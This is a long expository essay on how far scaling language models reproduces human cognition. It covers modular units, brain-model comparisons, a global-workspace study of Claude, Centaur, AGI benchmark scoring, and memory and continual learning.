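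The best evidence for separate parts comes from larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Fedorenko, one of the researchers, also helped make the case that these abilities are separate in the brain.

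They too used pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each unit, they calculated:

importance = (activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × effect of a small change in activity on the answer

A unit scores highly only if it both registers the difference between the two problems and influences the answer. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the most important 0.1% of units.

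Tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Because every task has the same number of selected units, this means two tasks share about 23% of their units within a domain and about 6% across domains. Two random selections would share about 0.1%. The domains are therefore distinct but far from fully separate, and even two tasks in the same domain rely mostly on different units.

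Han and colleagues then disabled the units that mattered for one task and tested the model on the other tasks. They disabled each unit by giving it the activity it would have had on the altered version of the problem, rather than setting it to zero.

| Units important for | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss of accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
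| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Removing these units comes much closer to impairing one ability while sparing the others. Models without their language units made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason, while models without their physical-reasoning units drew false conclusions in grammatical sentences. The effect was less selective for physical and social reasoning, where other tasks in the same domain lost only about four times as much accuracy as tasks in other domains.

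These results probably differ from those of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose damaged models produced gibberish, because the two groups chose units differently. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the units to zero, so their gentler method of disabling units can't fully explain the difference. They selected units for their effect on the answer, so they were less likely to pick ones that simply had large values.

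The choice of tasks also affects how modular a model looks. Nine of Han and colleagues' 20 formal-reasoning tasks are arithmetic, and some pose the same kind of sum in digits and in words. Seven of the nine physical-reasoning tasks use the same prompt template. High overlap within a domain is less surprising when the tasks are so similar. The researchers checked that similar wording did not explain their result. They also tested GPT-2, which can represent the words in the problems but can't solve the reasoning problems, and found that only language separated from the other domains. This control is useful, but the method identifies the units behind correct answers, so it can find little for problems that GPT-2 can't solve.

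The comparison with the brain also rests partly on an assumption. Han and colleagues matched each task to a brain network from what neuroscientists know about that network in general, and many of these tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner.

### What follows if the parts form unaided

Han and colleagues' results still weaken the argument that scaling is limited because the brain is modular, since training apparently produced specialised parts in these six models. The models had been through instruction training, so text prediction alone may not have produced those parts, but Han and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that instruction training leaves most circuits unchanged.

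They suggest that specialised parts form because they stop different tasks from interfering with each other. To predict the end of a detective novel, a network may have to weigh a suspect's motive and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same units did both jobs, the results could get mixed up, and learning more about bullets could damage what the network had learned about motives. Some neuroscientists think the brain is specialised because keeping most neurons quiet uses less energy. But training doesn't penalise a network for having active units, so saving energy can't be the only reason specialised parts form.

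Having separate parts for different abilities doesn't guarantee that a model is good at them. Hanna and colleagues point out that if models already separate formal from functional tasks and still struggle with the functional ones, separation is not enough. Han and colleagues looked for only four kinds of ability, so their results don't show whether training also produces other parts, such as one for storing new memories.

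AlKhamissi and other colleagues have tried building brain-like parts into a model. Their *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026) sends each token to only some of its subnetworks, or "experts". Developers normally use this mixture-of-experts design to save computation, but AlKhamissi's group trained the experts to specialise as brain networks do. According to Han and colleagues, the model reasoned as well as before and became easier to interpret and steer. These are good reasons to build in such parts, but they don't show that a model needs them to reason.

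### What a match with brain activity can show

Researchers have also compared models with brains directly. Volunteers read sentences in a scanner, and a model processes the same sentences. The researchers fit a formula that predicts the response of each patch of brain tissue as a weighted sum of the activity of the model's units. They test the formula on sentences left out of the fit and report the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

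AlKhamissi and colleagues tested how well units in language models predict activity in the human language network. They used two sets of brain scans, one of five people who each read 1,000 sentences and one of 15 people who read short passages. A small set of language-selective units predicted the activity better than an equally small set of randomly chosen units.

*From Language to Cognition* (2025), from the same group, tracked models of eight sizes through 34 checkpoints (copies saved during training). The models' match to the human language network followed their formal competence more closely than their functional competence. Sceptics would expect this, since they hold that the language network handles the form of language and leaves reasoning to other networks. But the finding also helps supporters of scaling, because a model's functional competence could improve without its match to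 the language network improving as much. The model was therefore probably learning to do something that the language network doesn't do.

A match of this kind shows that the model's units contain information related to what the brain area responds to, but not that the two process the information in the same way. Models and brains both respond to how common a word is and how well it fits the sentence, and a formula with many adjustable weights can use these shared responses to predict brain activity from the model's units. Mahowald and colleagues, who regard the match as real, don't claim that the parts of a model correspond one-to-one with those of the brain's language network.

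### A shared workspace

A mind made of specialised parts needs some way to combine their results. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processors in the brain work in parallel, outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that they can all read. The person can then report the information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. They built a tool, the Jacobian lens, that turns the vector at a middle layer into a ranked list of words. The lens estimates how a small change in the vector would alter the model's chances of producing each word, at that point or later. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to pick out words the model is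 generally disposed to produce, rather than those it happens to be producing in one context.

In one test, they told the model to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". The model wrote none of these words.

The researchers tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component of the vector with a rugby component, the model answered "Rugby".

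They also split the model's internal vectors for concepts into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's readable part brought that concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while an equally strong swap of the rest did so in only 5%.

The model's ability to report what the lens shows is partly guaranteed by definition, since the lens selects whatever the model tends to say. The other properties are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee them. When the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning.

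In another experiment, the model read a passage about past events. When the researchers asked it only to continue the passage, it used the past tense correctly, but the word "past" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. The model could use the tense without having it in the workspace, much as people follow rules of grammar without thinking about them while they talk.

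Gurnee and colleagues say the likeness to the brain is mostly functional. In the theory, separate processors compete to enter the workspace, which then broadcasts back to them through loops. Claude has no obviously separate input processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction each time it produces a token. The researchers also don't know whether a concept enters the workspace through the sudden, winner-takes-all surge of activity that the theory describes in brains. Their lens can only detect concepts named by a single token, so it probably misses many others.

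Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the neuroscientific version of the theory, wrote a commentary with the neuroscientist Lionel Naccache, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They see several close similarities to the human workspace. Their judgement carries weight, but they aren't fully independent reviewers, because Anthropic's researchers were still changing the report, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method at least works outside Anthropic. Neither the finding nor that example settles whether Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

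The workspace matters to the dispute over scaling because Fodor argued that reasoning can't be a module. A workspace lets specialised parts contribute to a single line of reasoning while staying specialised. Nobody designed the one in Claude, but further training added reactions to the user's message, such as empathy or concern about safety, which appeared while the model was still processing the message.

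### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Researchers can also start from behaviour and train a model to do what people do. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B. Han and colleagues found specialised parts in six models, including a version of Llama 3.1 70B.

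Binz and colleagues transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text containing more than ten million human choices. The experiments covered memory, learning and decision-making, among other things. Each transcript follows one participant through a whole session. The researchers kept Llama's original weights fixed and trained a small number of additional weights to predict each participant's next choice.

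Centaur predicted the choices in its test data well across many of the experiments, and it still predicted well after some changes to them. Its internal activity also became more similar to human brain activity, although nobody had trained it on brain scans. Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how the mind does many different tasks.

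*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, mainly objects that Centaur's close agreement with human choices doesn't show that it makes choices as people do. Training rewarded Centaur for that agreement, so the agreement shows only that the training worked.

Da Pelo and colleagues tested this on the two-step task, a standard experiment on planning. A participant makes a first choice that usually, but not always, leads to a particular second choice, and only the second can win a reward. When she wins after her first choice has led to the less usual second choice, she will make the same first choice again if she simply repeats what was rewarded. If she plans, she will switch, because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the second choice where she won. Her choices therefore help psychologists tell whether she is planning or repeating what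 was rewarded.

Other language models with no special training on the task predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did after retrieving a description of it, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's training also matched brain scans closely. These results don't make Centaur a bad predictor, and they cover only one of 160 tasks. But they make it hard to argue that Centaur succeeds on this task because it learned to do it the way people do.

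In a simpler test, Liu and Ding replaced the task description with an instruction to choose option A. A person who understood the instruction would choose A every time, but Centaur kept giving answers that suited the original experiment. Its predictions therefore can't depend on the instructions the way a participant's choices do.

Centaur might instead rely on regularities in the transcripts. If a participant has chosen the left slot machine in nine of the last ten rounds, she will probably choose it again. A model can make that prediction without representing what she believes about the machines, or even what her task is.

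Psychologists rarely ask volunteers to press the same button all session, so Liu and Ding's instruction was unlike most of Centaur's training data. A model can fail on an unusual experiment and still predict ordinary ones well. This is a reasonable defence of Centaur as a forecasting tool. A psychologist could use it to try out a study before paying for volunteers, as long as the study resembled earlier ones.

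It is a much weaker defence of Centaur as a theory of the mind. People can follow an unfamiliar instruction because of how they understand the task, so a model that works as they do should be able to follow it too. Combining both kinds of research would give stronger evidence. Researchers could disable the parts of Centaur that handle planning, if it has any, and check whether its choices in the two-step task then match those of someone who merely repeats what was last rewarded.

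## How models score across the range of human abilities

Centaur was trained on data from 160 experiments, which were not chosen to represent the whole mind. Testing whether a model has every human ability requires a list of those abilities, a test for each one, and people's scores for comparison. Psychologists have worked on the list for more than a century, mainly to build intelligence tests.

### Where the list comes from

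*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces the list back to 1904, when psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Factor analysis is a family of methods for turning such correlations into a smaller number of underlying abilities.

Suppose that many people take four tests: vocabulary, general facts, pattern puzzles and number series. The two tests of knowledge correlate at 0.6, and so do the two kinds of puzzle. Any knowledge test correlates with any puzzle at only 0.3. In the simplest version of the method, a person's total across all four tests captures this share of the differences between people:

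(1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 4 = 55%

Subtracting each person's puzzle scores from their knowledge scores captures a further share:

(1 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = 25%

A psychologist would conclude that people differ in one general factor and in two narrower abilities beneath it. In real data, the general factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people.

Raymond Cattell separated fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from the knowledge they have built up. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed the field's studies and arranged the results in three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and many narrow ones at the bottom. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory combines their work with John Horn's, and nearly all major intelligence tests now follow it.

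Factor analysis relies on differences between people, so it can't detect an ability that everybody has to the same degree. Almost every adult can tell that a chair seen from behind is the same chair, so a test of this ability would not distinguish between people and would be left off the list, even though a machine might fail it. The theory describes well how people differ, but it does not cover everything they can do.

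### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns this theory into a test for machines. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, and Gary Marcus. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

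| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Keep track of a list of numbers while changing it | 2% | 4% |
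| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a picture of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, or repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out text, or react to an image, as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
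| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 earned two thirds of its points in the first three rows, where learning from text helps most. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 added, 10 came from reading, writing and mathematics, 10 from vision and hearing, and 7 from reasoning. Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories, because neither kept what it learned once a conversation ended.

The marks also vary within each row. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate adaptation with a card-sorting test like the one Baldo and colleagues gave their stroke patients.

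Hendrycks and colleagues published these marks for their own battery, which is a collection of task descriptions with examples. A grader tries the tasks on the system, or uses the best tests available at the time, and judges whether the system can do them. This makes the battery harder to train for than a fixed set of questions, but it leaves more to the grader's judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other people might reach different totals. They ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, and a setting with longer reasoning might have changed some marks.

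The weights are also a choice, as they acknowledge. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, the same marks would give GPT-5 74%. Each ability has a maximum score, so a model gets no extra credit for reading faster than any person.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement and touch out of the battery because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. But physical skills such as riding a bicycle also require learning and prediction, so the battery misses some mental abilities. Even a score of 100% would therefore not show that a system had reproduced all of human cognition.

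A full score represents someone highly proficient in everything on the list, and few university graduates would reach it. GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it beats 57% of people or has 57% of an ordinary adult's abilities.

All these scores are for models from 2023 and 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd makes an informed guess that GPT-5.4 in a good harness would beat GPT-5, especially on memory, but he doubts that it would reach 100%.

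### Adding up uneven scores

A single total can hide a missing ability. As percentages of the maximum, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their ordinary average, the arithmetic mean, is

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57%

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0%

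The better average depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. A quiz team can make up for poor answers on sport with good ones on history, but a car's excellent brakes can't make up for a missing steering wheel. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that minds are more like the car, because mental abilities depend on one another. The proposed measure uses a family of averages:

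*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, and *p* sets how far strong scores can offset weak ones. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. GPT-5's score is 49% at *p* = 0.5. Fourati averages the results over every value of *p* from 1 down to −1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (The calculation starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published figure.)

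Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model that scored zero on storing memories could still score 90% overall, despite being badly impaired by amnesia. On Fourati's measure, a model with that zero and nine perfect scores would get about 36%, which reflects the impairment better.

The geometric mean has a weakness: it depends heavily on how close to zero a very low score is. To avoid multiplying by zero, Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% would give 39%. No memory test is precise enough to tell these cases apart, so much of the result depends on which number is chosen. A real improvement in GPT-5's memory score, from 0% to 30%, would add 3 points to its arithmetic mean but raise its geometric mean from 0% (without the replacement) to 54%.

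Fourati also notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, and that the model's 24% is closer to these scores than 57% is. This is poor support, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. A harder set of puzzles would have lowered the ARC-AGI-2 scores without changing the 24%.

A model that lacks even one human ability does not reproduce *all* of human cognition, whatever its average score. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Totals matter more in arguments about whether a model is "AGI", where the answer can depend on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The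 claim held only under a definition based on task performance, and not under the one based on a full psychological profile. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so others might judge them differently.

### Comparing a system with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues' framework at Google DeepMind adds what the earlier scores lack, a direct comparison with human volunteers. They too list ten faculties. Eight are basic:

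- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, so their list doesn't depend on how people differ from one another. It also includes control of a body, which they classify under generation. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but recommend measuring it alongside everything else.

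They propose to test a system like this:

1. Testers give the system several tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and at varied levels of difficulty. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent organisation checks both the tasks and the results.
2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
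3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of these people the system outscores. A system that beats 620 out of 1,000 people at memory tasks is at the 62nd percentile for memory.

A percentile is easier to interpret than a mark out of ten, but it can exaggerate small differences. If nearly everyone scores between 95% and 100% on an easy task, a system that scores 94% will rank near the bottom. The testers would also have to repeat each task, because the same system can give very different answers to the same question.

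Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness, which is a demanding standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Mental abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be higher, but most people would still score below the median on at least one. A low percentile can be enough to show that a system has a human ability at all, since a person at the 20th percentile for memory may forget a good deal but still has a memory.

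The framework's three example profiles describe invented systems. To profile real ones, researchers need better tests, especially for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest for tests of these five abilities, with $200,000 in prizes, and planned to publish the results on 1 June. It is unclear whether anyone has since produced a profile of a real system or a set of human scores for comparison.

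### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

In people, a limited working memory also limits reasoning, so a psychologist can learn something about a person's reasoning from a short test of working memory, such as repeating a long list of numbers in reverse order. The same inference can fail for a machine. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and none for on-the-spot reasoning, a profile that would be very strange in a person.

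An article from the University of Sydney (2026) goes further and says that a human ability test given to an AI measures only how well the AI does on that test. This overstates the problem. If a model solves hundreds of new problems of different kinds, its score is a good reason to expect it to solve the next similar one. But the tester can't assume that the score also predicts the other things it would predict in a person.

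One way to check whether a test measures only reasoning is to change the symbols in a problem and keep the rule. The University of Amsterdam's *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which children, adults and AI models solved letter puzzles. If "ab" changes to "ac", for example, what should "gh" become? The participants then had to apply the same logic to the Greek alphabet and to an alphabet of made-up symbols. Children got 67% of the problems right, compared with 34% for the models, which sometimes fell below 20% with the made-up symbols. The children had no trouble applying the rule to symbols they had never seen. For the models, the puzzles apparently measured familiarity with the alphabet as well as reasoning. Newer models may do better, but the method would work just as well on them.

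Human tests also assume that problems have a natural order of difficulty, so a child who can do the hard ones can nearly always do the easy ones. An examiner may therefore start an older child halfway through a test and give credit for the easier questions. Tenenbaum's example of two mathematics contests shows that this assumption can fail for a model. GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the high-school contest but missed more than a quarter of the third- and fourth-grade problems. Under the examiner's rule, it would have received full credit for those problems.

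*M3Kang* found a similar pattern in a larger set of problems, 1,747 questions from the Kangaroo contest, which more than six million children enter each year. Bigger models did better, but a model's score did not depend on the school grade a question was meant for. The models had trouble with both diagrams and basic mathematics, so weak vision probably explains some of the unevenness.

Newer models have done even better at the top end. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese technology companies, both claimed full marks on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). It is unclear whether the newest models have also caught up with eight-year-olds on the children's contest, and success at the olympiad doesn't show that they have.

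### A general factor among models

Researchers have looked for Spearman's pattern in machines by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Krakauer collected the published scores of 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, but eight benchmarks had enough data to compare. All 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

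Krakauer then analyzed the 19 models that had scores on each of five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90% of the differences between the models' scores, far more than *g* does in people. In an earlier study of 591 models, Ilić and Gignac had found a figure of about 66%.

Some of this is an effect of time, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated in a group of children aged four to fourteen, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. But when Krakauer adjusted for release dates, the general factor still accounted for 77%.

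The general factor may also be getting weaker. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, it accounted for 92% of the differences in their scores on four benchmarks. Among four models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length, it accounted for 64%. Krakauer thinks models are starting to specialise, but concedes that four models are too few to confirm it.

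He sees another sign of specialisation in what remains of the scores after the general factor is removed. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks then turn negative, and the average is −0.24. But most of this negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. Each model's five remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, which makes the average correlation about −0.25 whatever the benchmarks measure. The pairs that stay positively correlated, such as competition mathematics with advanced science and school mathematics with programming, are better evidence of specialisation.

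A general factor in models' scores doesn't show that they have a single underlying ability, just as *g* doesn't prove that people do. Some psychologists regard *g* as a real cause, such as the efficiency of the brain, while others regard it as only a summary of many overlapping skills. Models also resemble one another partly because developers train them on much the same text. Ilić and Gignac concluded that "achievement" was a better term than "intelligence" for what they found, because the scores seemed to reflect accumulated knowledge more than fluid reasoning.

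The general factor also covers only the abilities that the benchmarks test. All five benchmarks in Krakauer's main analysis are written exams in the areas where models are strongest. Adding a test of long-term memory storage might not have changed the result, because a test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with anything. Models can therefore have a stronger general factor than people do even if they all lack the same human ability.

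## Memory and learning after training

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, because conversations don't change its weights. Unless other software saves the text, a user may have to correct the same mistake in every new conversation.

Human memory has more parts than a language model's. Working memory holds a handful of items for a few seconds, such as a phone number someone is about to dial. Episodic memory stores events, such as yesterday's lunch, and semantic memory stores general knowledge, such as what a restaurant is. Over weeks and years, a process called consolidation makes memories more stable, and the features that many events share can become general knowledge. A child who has eaten out often enough knows that the bill comes at the end, even if she has forgotten most of the meals.

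A model's weights contain a great deal of general knowledge. Its context serves as working memory and holds far more than human working memory does, but nothing moves from the context into the weights.

### What H.M. lost

Henry Molaison, known to scientists as H.M., had severe epilepsy. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures became less frequent, but H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner studied him for decades, and he never learned to recognise her.

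He still spoke fluently, did crosswords and scored above average on intelligence tests. He could keep a number in mind by repeating it, but once distracted, he forgot both the number and that he had been asked to remember it. He had also lost many of his memories from the few years before the operation, but still knew a good deal about his childhood. This suggests that new memories depend on the hippocampus, and depend on it less as they age.

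Like a chatbot, H.M. had language, old knowledge and a working memory, but could not form new memories of events. Unlike a deployed model's weights, however, his brain still changed with practice. When Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, his mistakes decreased over three days of practice, although each day he believed that he had never done the task before.

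### Why new learning can erase old learning

Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but they would risk catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what the network learned before. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery of this problem to work on small neural networks in 1989.

Suppose that a tiny network judges whether a bird can fly by adding two weights, one for "bird" and one for the species. An answer of 1 means yes and 0 means no. After training on many flying birds, the "bird" weight is 1 and every species weight is 0, so the answer for a robin is 1 + 0 = 1. The developer then trains the network only on penguins. Its answer for a penguin is also 1, which is wrong, and the algorithm divides the correction equally between the two weights that produced it:

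penguin: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0
robin: 0.5 + 0 = 0.5

The network is now right about penguins but no longer gives a clear answer on whether robins can fly, although none of the new examples concerned robins. If it then learns about ostriches and, after that, kiwis, the "bird" weight falls to 0.25 and then 0.125, and its answer for robins is close to a definite no.

The developer can avoid this by alternating examples of robins and penguins. The weights then settle at about 0.67 for "bird", 0.33 for "robin" and −0.67 for "penguin", which gives the right answer for both. But the developer has to keep the old examples and train on them again. Large models have the same problem on a far bigger scale, and making them larger may not fix it, since Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

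In 1995 the psychologist James McClelland and two neuroscientists, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly, proposed that the brain avoids the problem by having two learning systems. The hippocampus learns fast, storing each new experience in a pattern of neurons that overlaps little with other patterns, so a new memory does little damage to old ones. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly. The hippocampus replays new memories to it, partly during sleep, mixed in with other experiences, much like the robins and penguins. Someone who sees her first penguin can therefore remember it at once and adjust her idea of birds gradually.

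The theory explains why H.M. kept his old knowledge when he lost the ability to store new events. Later experiments on rats showed that the neocortex can also learn quickly when new information fits what the animal already knows, so the division between fast and slow learning is not strict. Pre-training resembles the slow system because it makes many small changes to the weights from a mixture of texts. A language model has no fast system that feeds what it learns into those weights.

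### Substitutes for a fast memory

The simplest substitute for updating a model's weights is a longer context. According to Transformer, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens, or 25 novels. New employees often need six months to become useful. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the hope that all six months of experience might one day fit into the context, which would make weight updates unnecessary.

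An employee who reads, hears and writes 50,000 words on each of 125 working days gets through 6.25 million words, or roughly 8 million tokens. This is four times what Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold in its context window, and it leaves out everything else the employee sees. In the standard design, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so four times the text needs about sixteen times as many comparisons. Newer designs reduce the computation, but a model still has to find the relevant remark among millions of words.

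Retrieval keeps documents and past conversations outside the model and adds to the prompt only the passages that a search finds. This takes much less computation than including everything, but the search can miss the right passage. If a user asks what to pack for a family picnic, the model may suggest walnut bread, because a search for "picnic" might not turn up a note about a walnut allergy. The user's friends would think of the allergy without searching for it.

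Finding the right text isn't always enough for a model to complete a task. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, use a test in which a model serves customers of a simulated bank and has to look up the rules in about 700 documents. The best published models completed around 25% of the tasks, and only about 40% when testers put the right documents into the context.

A model can also write notes for itself, as in the walnut example. Tablan and his co-authors had the model Mistral Large try each of 97 banking tasks four times and write down a rule for next time after each attempt. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of a version without notes when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also saw the correct steps after a failure. In the second case, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the version without notes never solved. The model was repeating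 the same tasks, though, so it could partly look up the answers in its notes. The researchers' company makes the note-keeping system.

Notes leave out information and can preserve mistakes. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, a system built on Claude Opus 5 added a rule against many other combinations to its own instructions, including one that would have worked. With another model, Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier games worked at least as well as any method that summarised them, but with Opus 5, two of the summarising methods reached higher scores than the full record did.

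The remaining option is to change the weights a little. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing a few recipes but poorly for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Other methods protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In the bird example, this would keep "bird" at 1 and lower "penguin" to −1, so the output for robins would not change.

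*RPMem* (2026) describes a system that stores what it learns about a user in parameters that carry over between sessions. With five language models, it answered questions 6 to 20 percentage points more accurately than the better of two alternatives, a model with no history and one with the full history in its context. However, recalling users' preferences is a narrow test of memory.

Google's Hope design is closer to the brain's two systems, with some parts of the network changing quickly and others slowly. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* reports that Hope beat a standard transformer on tests of language and common-sense reasoning, but IBM's Gabe Goodhart says the results do not solve forgetting.

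### Whether a notebook counts as a memory

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. A model with a huge context uses working memory in place of long-term storage, which takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of experience. In their view, retrieval hides two weaknesses. Models can't reliably recall what their weights contain, and they have no record of their own experience that they can keep revising. People who see only the good results may then overestimate how general the system is. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a module that keeps adjusting the weights, perhaps a LoRA adapter, as a possible long-term memory.

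The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the classic argument that external records can be part of a person's memory in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his memory as long as he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a similarly practical view of language models. Transformer reports that he expects the result to be indistinguishable from human learning if developers "keep scaling systems".

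I think Clark and Chalmers have the better argument if the claim is about performance. If a system with a notes file could do everything that people do with their memories, it would be odd to insist that it had no memory. But much of what people learn is harder to write down than an address. H.M. got better at tracing the star by practicing, without notes, and written instructions would have been a poor substitute.

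Models can also use each other's notes, which people can't do with memories. Tablan and colleagues let Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 read the notes that the other had written, and both did better than they had without notes. This is closer to using a colleague's manual than to remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that looking things up in a file is a different process from human memory, which counts against the claim that a model remembers as people do.

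### How well current systems learn from experience

Rising scores over a series of tasks don't prove that a system is learning, because the later tasks may be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same tasks, once with its history and once with a fresh start every time. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

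gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

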